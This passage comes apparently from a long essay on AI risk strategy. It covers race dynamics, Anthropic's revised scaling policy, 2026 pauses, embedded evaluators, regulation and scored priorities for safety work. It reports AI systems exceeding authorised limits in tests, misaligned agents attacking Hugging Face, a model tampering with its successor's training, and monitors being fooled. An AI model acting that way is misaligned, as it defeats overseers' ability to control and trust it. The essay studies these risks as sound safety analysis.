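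Shared ownership is a fairly strong check because it relies on self-interest, although merged companies might become too powerful for any government to control. IAIA's informal authority is a weak check. If IAIA is a private nonprofit, it can monitor only the companies that let it in.

Karnofsky mentions stronger tools. Suppliers of computing power could favour companies that IAIA endorses, legislatures could authorise the government in advance to act on its recommendations, and AI chips could have features that let outsiders monitor or even shut them down. These tools would work against a dishonest company, but they would also give IAIA much more power to misuse if it were dishonest itself.

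The drastic measures become the most dangerous part of the plan, because a company that is losing has a reason to exaggerate the threat from the leader. Suppose 5% of projects are about to cause a catastrophe. An honest agency flags 90% of those and mistakenly flags 2% of the harmless ones, so 70% of the projects it flags are dangerous (0.045 ÷ 0.064). If the losing company's friends run the agency, and it still flags 90% of the dangerous projects but now flags 20% of the harmless ones, only 19% of the projects it flags are dangerous (0.045 ÷ 0.235). A government that bombed data centres on such advice would usually be attacking a harmless project.

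### Do companies want to race?

In most failure stories, companies race because each is afraid of falling behind if it slows down alone. On this view, the race is a coordination failure, since they would all prefer to slow down together.

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, rejected this account in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He thinks too many people in AI don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks, and others may accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history. He expects that if Anthropic dropped out, its competitors would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit. Even if everyone who shares his fears left the industry, he thinks progress would slow only slightly, and that the slowdown would come mainly from having fewer skilled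 people working on AI.

This also affects whether it is wrong to work at an AI company. Karnofsky agrees that people shouldn't litter, because the world would be better if everyone who thinks as they do stopped. He thinks this reasoning doesn't apply to leaving an AI company, because his decision to leave would have almost no connection with the decisions of people who want to win.

He has a personal interest in this conclusion because his wife is Anthropic's president and co-founder, which gives him a large financial stake in the company. His thought experiment also covers only half of the coordination account, the case in which worried people leave without conditions. A company that wouldn't slow down after a rival left might still slow down under an agreement that bound everyone.

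The two accounts recommend different remedies, and a mixture is possible.

| What a company wants | What it does if rivals slow down | What might slow it |
|---|---|---|
| To go slowly, provided that rivals do too | Slows down | Reliable evidence about what rivals are doing |
| For everyone to go slowly, except itself | Speeds up | Evidence about rivals, and a penalty for cheating |
| To win, because it doubts or accepts the risk | Speeds up | A law, or an event that changes its mind |

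A voluntary agreement can fail even if most companies belong in the top row. If each of four leading companies has an independent 70% chance of being there, the chance that all four are is only 0.7⁴, or 24%. A single company that wants to win would limit how long the other three can wait. Karnofsky could therefore be wrong about most companies and still be right that the race needs more than a voluntary agreement.

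One reader of Karnofsky's deployment analysis doubted that the pressure to race has deep strategic causes. The reader argued that companies don't seem to know what they or their rivals would do with great power, so they can hardly be racing over a difference in plans. If the causes are mostly psychological, the reader thought, fairly small incentives might overcome them. This seems too optimistic for companies that depend on investors, but it is a good reason to ask each company what it fears losing.

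### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, describing it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, removed that implication. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". If one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

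Karnofsky led the work on the new version, but in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) he repeats that he doesn't see the race as a coordination problem. The two positions are partly compatible, since one company can't control the total risk whether its rivals are frightened or eager. But a company that believed its rivals were only frightened would probably put more effort into a joint pause.

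Under the old policy, if a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards and use its evidence to persuade others to act. Anthropic (2026) reported that the thresholds pushed it to build better filters for dangerous requests, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. But Anthropic couldn't tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial might have helped, but such trials take so long that more powerful models arrive before the results.

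Karnofsky adds that protecting models from state-backed thieves, the next level of security, might have required a pause of years. He feared that a company that stopped alone on ambiguous evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm. Crossing a threshold would also have been extremely expensive, which gave staff an incentive to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it.

Two conditional promises to delay remain in the new policy:

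- **A clear lead:** if Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead.
- **Careful rivals:** if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match them.

Neither promise is likely to apply often. A two-month lead is hardly a clear one, and one careless or secretive competitor is enough to cancel the other promise.

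The change saved Anthropic from a possible long delay but lost it some trust. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a convincing sign of danger and might have pushed others to act. Reporting high risk and then justifying deployment won't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new transparency measures, which include a risk report every three to six months.

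Williams and Freund became more positive about the policy as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, partly because earlier versions let it relax its safeguards if rivals didn't have equivalent ones. They would rather a company be honest about its limits than leave a promise in its policy that it won't fulfil. Their preference is reasonable, but it leaves the public depending on the company's judgement at each decision. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

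### What the pauses of 2026 cost

Later in the year, companies did hold back some work, mostly after incidents or bad test results.

| When | What the company held back | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account |
| August | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models it was preparing for release, and delayed its largest planned run | Two weeks of that training, and longer on the large run |
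| August | Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments | Several weeks of that work |
| September | OpenAI paused other training and testing with tools for its most capable models | Progress on those models until it had better safeguards |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests | A release planned for October |
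| November | Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model and put general releases of new frontier models on hold | At least six weeks of training, and any sales from the delayed releases |

The figure for Mythos comes from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post that quotes Amodei as saying Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk" of its lead. Anthropic has been more open about its decision to delay pretraining from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if security and alignment aren't good enough by January.

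Six weeks is a large part of a two-month lead and several times the roughly one-week gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's top models on Epoch AI's index. The delay may set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, because staff can keep improving its existing models in the meantime.

The immediate financial cost was harder to see. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November, and Tech Trenches reports that they rose about 7% on the morning the delay became news. A stock index added the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had postponed a training run for more than a month and that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors.

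According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the company used some of the time to move dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 to follow, and to fix over 18,000 internal security problems. Those figures describe effort, and outsiders can't tell from them how much safer the next model will be.

### Whether rivals followed

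Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed in September that companies slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers couldn't have learned much from the weak models of 2023. Two things changed his mind: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

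- **Embedded evaluators:** companies give outside experts roughly the access that employees have.
- **Democratic coordination:** companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the idea in general but added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would do little about internal deployment, since a company could still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

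Anthropic's restraint had no visible effect on Google, which kept releasing new frontier models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four between mid-October and 18 November. The page is partisan and a weak source, but the point holds even if its count is off.

Karnofsky's account explains Google's behaviour fairly well, but it explains OpenAI's less well. By his account, a rival should have welcomed Anthropic's call and hurried ahead, but OpenAI matched one commitment and had paused some training of its own. OpenAI also had other reasons to slow down, because its agents had attacked real organisations and it faced investigations. Companies seem more willing to slow down when an accident has already made moving fast riskier for them.

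The best test of the two accounts would be for a government to offer every leading company a binding and verifiable limit, but nobody has tried this yet. A company that was only afraid of falling behind should support the limit, while one that wanted to win should lobby against it. Companies can't easily arrange such a limit themselves, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back production. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

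### A waiting period between generations

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay (Amodei, 2026), outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and control over the pace of capabilities. Under the speed limit, the most unusual of the five, a company that trains a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier model. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself and may lengthen it over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

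The time lost to the rule depends on how much each new model speeds up research. Suppose the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one. During a wait of *T* days, staff work at the old pace, so they lose *T* × (1 − 1/*s*) days of work at the new pace.

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.3 days lost | 5.5 days lost | 8.2 days lost |
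| 2 times | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |

The rule slows progress only slightly when progress is gradual, and much more when one model greatly speeds up development of the next, which is when people most need time to study the new model. It also limits the number of model generations per year. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 90-day wait about four. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from accelerating out of control.

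Its definitions are weak. A company might make many small updates and claim that none of them was a much more capable model. The company also decides which work counts as safety research, although better methods for training honest systems may also make them more capable. Someone inside the company would have to check compliance because, as Tech Trenches points out, outsiders never saw the original date for Anthropic's training run and couldn't see whether staff observed the 14 days.

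### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons this isn't enough. A misaligned model can do serious damage inside a company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor's training. The danger also depends on things a tester can't find in the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover all its work. The attack on Hugging Face began during development, so a test of the final version couldn't have caught it. The argument is sound, though Apollo has a stake in it because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself.

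Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material.

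Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, is in a tier whose members need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier get more information and can publish without approval.

Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The fear is understandable, since what makes a model dangerous may also make it valuable. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators but thinks their access falls short of the original promise.

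The companies also choose their evaluators. An evaluator that wants to keep its contract, or win one from another company, may soften its report. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic has proposed that federal law bar evaluators from having financial ties to the developer and set up a rating and assignment system to stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator.

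Amodei's model for this is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the largest banks. But access doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had seen serious weaknesses but hadn't forced the bank to fix them in time. METR can't force Anthropic to do anything and can only publish what it finds.

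### Who can stop a company

IAIA combines knowledge of what companies are doing with enough influence to stop them. In 2026, that knowledge and influence mostly belonged to different bodies. METR had access to companies, while the bodies with legal powers relied heavily on what companies told them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the broadest American commitment. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it in September and promised internal controls, a board committee and outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

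State laws go further. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act, which covers general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, gives regulators the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate these models, order changes to them, and restrict them or withdraw them from the market.

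| Check | Whom it covers | What triggers it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Companies that admit them | Continuous access | A critical report |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | The companies' own audits | Embarrassment |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A serious incident, which they must usually report within 15 days | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
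| New York RAISE Act | Similar developers | A serious incident, which they must report within 72 hours | A fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | A breach of duties, or a serious risk | Restriction or withdrawal, and a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
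| US–China incident channel | The two governments | A serious incident that one side chooses to report | Nothing automatic |

For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, a state fine of $1 million equals about ten minutes' revenue, while a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue. The state fine alone would seldom change the company's decision about a release, although the publicity and lawsuits that might follow could.

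Most of these laws focus on transparency, and companies can comply without changing much. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for California alongside its main safety policy, and he suspects that an unwilling company could game a required risk report without much difficulty. The European law has real force, but it mainly covers models that companies place on the European market. It is doubtful whether it applies to a research prototype that never leaves the company, such as the one that led the Hugging Face attack.

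Amodei's proposed law would close much of that gap. According to Diario TI, regulators could block training and internal use as well as release, and companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Amodei opposes replacing state laws with a single federal law in most areas, and wants states to remain free to set stricter rules. He would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the new law.

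The channel between Washington and Beijing addresses a different failure, the kind of mutual suspicion that leads to a first strike in Barak's story. A quick message could at least prevent a government from mistaking an escaped AI system for a deliberate attack. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

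But a government can report only the incidents it knows about. OpenAI took weeks to report the Medicare breach even after finding it. A channel that relies on information this old is of little use in a crisis, so its value depends on how quickly companies have to report to their own governments.

### Objections to the rules

Some critics think such rules would protect the companies that propose them. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that rules for developers with large legal teams would let those developers write the rules and shut everyone else out.

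In response, Amodei proposes regulating only the companies at the frontier, and Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly argued for sparing smaller ones. This helps a start-up, but not a company about to become large. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in revenue and 10% for one that has just reached $500 million. Regulators could reduce the problem by phasing in the duties or paying for some of the audits. The speed limit might even work against the company with the most capable model, which would have to wait while its followers caught up.

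Le Pogam's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. A law could guard against a panicked ban like the one in Barak's story by requiring officials to publish their reasons, letting courts review each order, and making orders expire unless renewed. But these protections take time, so an agency facing an immediate danger might have to act first and defend its decision later.

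Delay can also cause deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI will eventually prevent a million deaths a year, and a six-week delay postpones all of that benefit by six weeks, about 115,000 more people would die. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the delay would still prevent more deaths than it causes, in expectation, as long as it reduces the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.0014 percentage points, or about one in 70,000.

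That is a low threshold, and the real harm from a delay is probably smaller, since doctors and scientists can keep using existing models. But a delay that doesn't improve safety still leads to deaths, with no benefit. Karnofsky similarly argues that burdensome rules with little safety benefit encourage company staff to follow only the letter of the rules and make people resent safety work in general.

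Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first. He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would determine this.

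How far apart the two sides are depends on capability thresholds that haven't been set yet. Under Amodei's fifth principle, a regulator would block models that crossed the thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he proposes no values for them. Low thresholds and a demand for strong evidence of safety could stop frontier training as completely as a ban, while if the thresholds were high, the harm might be done before any company reached them.

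## Ranking safety work across several scenarios

Nobody can do all the safety work these scenarios call for, so nearcasters have to set priorities. A measure that helps in one scenario may backfire in another, so it makes sense to test each measure against a range of futures, as CFG recommends. A nearcaster first needs a list of measures to test.

### From a failure to a task

Each item on the list comes from working backwards from a failure to something that a particular person could start this week. "Stop the race" isn't specific enough. In Barak's hot mess story, officials might have chosen a narrower rule than a ban on all new models if companies had kept suitable records of how the attackers used AI and settled in advance who could read them. A company's security team and a government lawyer could draft such an agreement now.

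The table does the same for a few other failures.

| Failure in the story | Work that can start now | Who can do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials ban all new models after an attack | Agree on records for investigators and draft narrow emergency rules | AI companies and security agencies | The first serious attack |
| Staff see agents misbehave but let the test continue | Write and rehearse a rule for stopping tests | Company managers | The next high-risk test |
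| Courts and legislators can't follow what the executive does with AI | Give their staff strong models and training | Legislatures and funders | The executive relies on AI for major decisions |
| Two governments want to pause but can't check on each other | Build and test ways to inspect data centres | Governments and outside engineers | The start of negotiations |

Each person can rule out many ideas by checking the "who" column. A student can't sign a treaty, but might help design the inspections it would need. The order also depends on the deadlines, so the rule for stopping tests has to come first even if inspections matter more in the end.

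Working backwards from a scenario to safety priorities is harder when the scenario has no single main cause, as in *Catastrophe through Chaos*, but doing this for several scenarios helps a little. A war scare, a stolen model and a rogue system would all be worse if officials learned about them a month late, so faster reporting is useful whichever happens first.

### Control and distribution

Many measures move a society towards either control or distribution, and *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* treats this as the most important trade-off between scenarios. Control means restricting who can use powerful models, read AI research or download a model's weights. Distribution means spreading access and benefits widely, and letting more people see what companies and governments do with AI. Control makes it harder for a terrorist to get help, but it could leave a few people with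 tools nobody else has.

Barak strikes the balance differently for different dangers. In cybersecurity he leans towards distribution, because he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers. A hospital that can't afford round-the-clock security staff could use an AI agent to install updates and watch its network. Attackers may adopt AI sooner, so he wants companies and governments to give defenders a head start. He is less sure about biological weapons. Models can refuse to help make them, but open models keep improving, so he sees refusals mainly as a way to gain time for screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines faster.

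A widely available model can also be monitored. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer considering whether to use an American model. The officer has little to lose by trying if the worst outcome is a refusal, but trying is much more dangerous if someone might notice and expose the whole plot.

Barak worries most about concentration of power. A government that replaces officials with AI systems no longer has to fear leaks, resignations or refusals to pursue its opponents. One answer is to train AI systems to resist such orders, but Barak doesn't want an AI deciding on its own to publish state secrets, and an AI in a classified facility knows too little about the outside world to judge. He would rather give strong AI tools to legislators, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens. An AI monitor can read large numbers of documents, and its operators can erase its memory afterwards,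 so a government could let it see secrets that it wouldn't show a human inspector. This is promising, but if the executive writes the monitor's instructions, it may be able to keep the monitor from reporting abuses.

Barak thinks some work would be good in most scenarios:

- technical safety research, which also makes AI trustworthy enough to use for oversight
- stronger defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases
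- laws against AI-assisted surveillance and seizures of power
- AI tools for oversight bodies
- AI monitors that check customers' use of AI for weapons work, without letting people read the data
- spreading the economic gains, so that most voters don't bear the costs while a few people get rich

A pause is harder to rank, because companies that stopped training models but kept selling them might fight harder for customers before training resumed. It could also protect the leading companies from newcomers, and intrusive inspections could give the inspectors too much power. But Barak was pleasantly surprised that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* combines its long delay with open research and broad access to AI. So a society can control how fast AI advances while distributing the AI it already has.

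### Scoring three measures

An invented example shows how a nearcaster might compare measures. The three scenarios are the hot mess, a misaligned system inside a company, and a concentration of power in a few hands. Each score is how many points of risk a measure removes in a scenario, so a negative score means the measure adds risk. The last two columns weight the scenarios, in that order, by two people's estimates of how likely they are.

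| Measure | Hot mess | Misaligned internal system | Concentration of power | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting access to powerful models | −1 | 3 | −3 | −0.2 | 2.0 |
| AI tools for oversight bodies | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Monitoring a company's internal use of AI | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

For example, the first total for restricting access is:

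0.5 × (−1) + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × (−3) = −0.2

Monitoring ranks first for both people. Restricting access is harmful on the first set of weights and nearly the best measure on the second. A smaller disagreement could also change whether restriction helps or harms. If the other two scenarios keep their relative weights of 5 to 2, restriction helps if the misaligned system scenario has a weight above about 34%. Two people who put that weight at 30% and 40% would want opposite policies on access, and neither could easily show that the other was wrong.

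Monitoring is a safer choice than restriction here because it does at least as well in every scenario. Oversight tools are a better choice than monitoring only if concentration of power seems more than 1.5 times as likely as a misaligned system.

But the scores are as open to dispute as the weights. Suppose the misaligned system can fool its monitor, so monitoring scores 0 in the middle column. Monitoring's totals then fall to 0.7 and 0.2, and oversight tools rank first under the first set of weights and restriction under the second. The case for monitoring therefore depends heavily on whether misalignment stays bounded, and research on that question could be worth more than better estimates of each scenario's probability.

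The totals also leave out how much effort each measure takes. If monitoring needed three times as many people as oversight tools, then under the first set of weights it would remove about 0.5 points for the same effort, compared with 1.1 for oversight tools. The tenth person assigned to a project also usually adds less than the first, so the best plan will probably include more than one measure.

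### How much time is left

Hobbhahn recommends triage if timelines are short. He thinks it is too late to reach a very low level of risk, and that people can only reduce it along the way. If a project has no clear route to an effect within a year, he doubts that the research will be both finished and adopted in time. He wants more people, though not everyone, to work this way as the evidence for short timelines grows.

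A strict one-year limit can exclude the best project. Suppose a two-year project would remove 10 points of risk and has a 40% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives, for an expected reduction of 4 points. A one-year project that would remove 3 points and has an 80% chance of finishing in time has an expected reduction of 2.4 points. Karnofsky wanted Magma to start its slowest jobs first for much the same reason. Triage works better when it accounts for the chance that a project will finish too late than when it rules out all slow projects.

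Some strategy researchers would instead postpone work on distant questions, such as how to divide up space or write laws for superintelligent agents. They expect AI to multiply the amount of research people can do, perhaps a hundredfold, so today's work on those questions would soon count for little. They think people should now study what they need to know before that happens, such as how early AI systems will affect governments and which early decisions will be hard to reverse.

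AI help with distant questions may not arrive in time. If there is a 50% chance that later AI-assisted work makes today's work unnecessary, today's work loses about half its value. Suppose answering a distant question would be worth 10 points without that help, and answering an urgent one would be worth 4. The distant question is still the better choice unless the chance of timely help is above 60%. The option to postpone a question will therefore seldom settle its priority alone.

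Help from AI could come too late if it exists only inside one company, or if AI becomes good at engineering well before it becomes good at philosophy. One of the creators of *AI 2040* at the AI Futures Project thinks AI systems may become philosophically competent enough to solve nearly all the remaining problems, but agrees that this could be very difficult and may not happen by default. Extra research also can't speed up everything. Officials need time to learn whom to trust, and vaccine factories take time to build.

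A ranking can also go out of date quickly. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* gives Magma separate rules for dividing its resources between goals at different times. Work on a monitor might be the top priority in January, but by June it might be more important to persuade a rival to use it.

### How much cooperation to expect

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sorts plans by political will, meaning how hard companies and governments are trying to reduce the risk. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, summarises Greenblatt's scale. In Plan D, which is roughly today's world, perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. In Plan A, a strong, enforced international agreement slows development. Plans B and C lie between them.

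Greenblatt first estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. He later raised the Plan A figure to about 19%, which reduces the difference between the plans from 38 percentage points to 26. These estimates are one person's judgement, and such a large revision shows that the exact figures deserve little weight. The comparison may also overstate the effect of political will. In a world that reaches Plan A, people have probably seen clearer evidence of danger, which would have made companies somewhat more careful anyway.

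The scale suggests choosing work that suits the political will you expect. CeSIA's head objects that people can also try to change political will. Suppose a campaign has a 2% chance of moving the world from Plan D to Plan A. On the later figures, which put the two plans' risks 26 points apart, the campaign would remove 0.02 × 26, or 0.52, points of risk on average. A research programme that cuts the Plan D risk by 1% of its value would remove 0.45 points. The campaign reduces risk by more if its chance of success is above about 1.7%, but nobody knows how to estimate a chance that small.

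The evidence for doing more advocacy is mixed. By one estimate, American AI governance has 3.6 researchers for every advocate. SaferAI, which rates companies' safety practices, gives the best company 35%. A company that adopted every good practice found in the industry would get 59%, so companies are ignoring measures that already exist, but researchers still have useful measures to find. Persuasion is also slow. In one study of doorstep conversations, ten minutes with a voter shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. CeSIA does advocacy itself, and its head tells readers to discount the argument for more of it accordingly.

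*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) assumes a company that is in a rush and talks about AI risk in general but doesn't take misalignment seriously. Ten employees who do take it seriously can gather evidence of danger, add safeguards and do alignment research, as long as the company finds it easier to let them carry on than to fire them. Their measures can use only a little of the company's computing power, perhaps 3%, and can't make other people's jobs harder. Shlegeris's 2023 talk, by contrast, assumed a sensible company.

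Some readers thought even this was too optimistic. One argued that almost everything useful interferes with other people's work, and that ten people might get 0.3% of the computing power. The same reader made an exception for monitoring internal use after the fact, because checking logs later doesn't delay anyone's work. Such monitoring can't stop an action, as the Medicare breach showed, but the staff who review the logs could use their findings to argue for a monitor that can.

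The priorities of people elsewhere depend on how many careless companies there are. If one careless company is far ahead, Shlegeris thinks safety staff at its rivals should perhaps concentrate on research that the leader could adopt. If several companies are level, staff at a careless one should try to prevent a disaster there and leave it to others to do research for the wider world.

Karnofsky is more hopeful about what companies will accept. In his July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he listed 39 projects he wanted someone to take on. They included training deceptive models to study how to detect deception, and preventing anyone from planting a hidden loyalty in a model. A few years earlier, much of the work was theory or trying to make people care. Now, he said, researchers can usually tell whether they have solved the problem they set out to solve.

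Karnofsky especially wants people to design safety measures cheap enough for a company to adopt without falling behind. His model is the campaign for cage-free eggs. Activists had spent years asking people to stop eating meat, but they made much more progress when they asked grocers and restaurant chains to pledge one affordable change. Roughly half the companies, perhaps more, kept their pledges. Karnofsky accepts that this approach would only reduce the risk, and that making it really low would require government rules for everyone.

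If half the companies keep a pledge on hen welfare, many hens benefit, because each farm that changes helps its own birds. The same level of compliance may be worth much less in AI, where one careless company could harm everyone. Companies also don't automatically adopt good measures that others develop. CeSIA's head complains that more than a year after Anthropic published a method for filtering dangerous requests, nobody had produced a ready-made version for other companies to install. Building one would fit Karnofsky's approach well.

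### What governments might do

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) organise about 400 research questions around four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They rate each scenario on four risks, including "lock-in", meaning permanently harmful conditions such as a stable worldwide dictatorship.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
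|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work, and eventually use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The American government races to control AI development worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies carry on with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

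Barnett and Scher prefer the Off Switch and Halt scenario and consider the risk in the other three unacceptable. Their ratings assume that countries manage to bring about each scenario, though they list difficulty as a drawback of Off Switch and Halt. A nearcaster should therefore also ask how likely an agreement is and what a partly implemented one would achieve. Barnett and Scher offer a partial answer. The "off switch" is only the ability to stop AI development, so a government that doubts the danger might still want parts of it, such as knowing where the big data centres are and having an emergency plan.

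Some of their questions matter in all four scenarios, such as who owns the world's AI chips and how quickly models are improving. Others concern how to move from a worse scenario to a better one, for example how a national project could recognise that it had become too dangerous to continue. Including questions about moving between scenarios is an advantage over the scoring example, which treats the scenarios as fixed.

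*We need breadth-first AI safety plans* (2026) calls this the broadest published plan and contrasts it with Google's April 2025 plan, which depends on at least eight conditions. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43% of the time. The essay recommends choosing actions that still work when the conditions for the others fail, which is a good reason to choose measures as a set. In the scoring example, a second monitor might fail along with the first, while AI tools for courts would still be useful against a human seizure of power.

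### Different verdicts on the same work

These approaches can give very different priority to protecting a leading model from theft. In a US National Project, strong security ranks near the top because it helps to preserve the American lead. Under Threat of Sabotage, security has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves open whether real security would fall within that range, so strengthening it could upset the balance. Under Hobbhahn's triage, quick repairs would come before a secure operating system that takes years to build. Shlegeris's ten employees could hardly impose strict security on colleagues who would have to work under it.

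People also disagree about methods for verifying a halt. Barnett and Scher want them ready before anyone decides to stop. Barak also wants research on them, but worries about what intrusive inspectors might do with their power. CeSIA's head thinks persuading officials matters more, because the basic methods are already good enough to start with. The question is barely relevant to the ten employees, because their company won't slow its own work and so won't let them design a treaty.

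There is much more agreement about monitoring internal use. Barak and Karnofsky favour it, and a basic version passes the one-year test. MIRI's researchers would probably consider it inadequate, since good monitoring at one company doesn't help governments stop the others. That objection applies only to relying on monitoring alone, so it isn't a reason to delay monitoring.

### Does safety work help reckless companies?

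Karnofsky's *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* recommends alignment research, standards and monitoring, information security, and successful but careful AI companies. He acknowledges that many people who worry about AI risk assume even careful companies do more harm than good. Some critics think small improvements make things worse by giving cover to companies that should stop.

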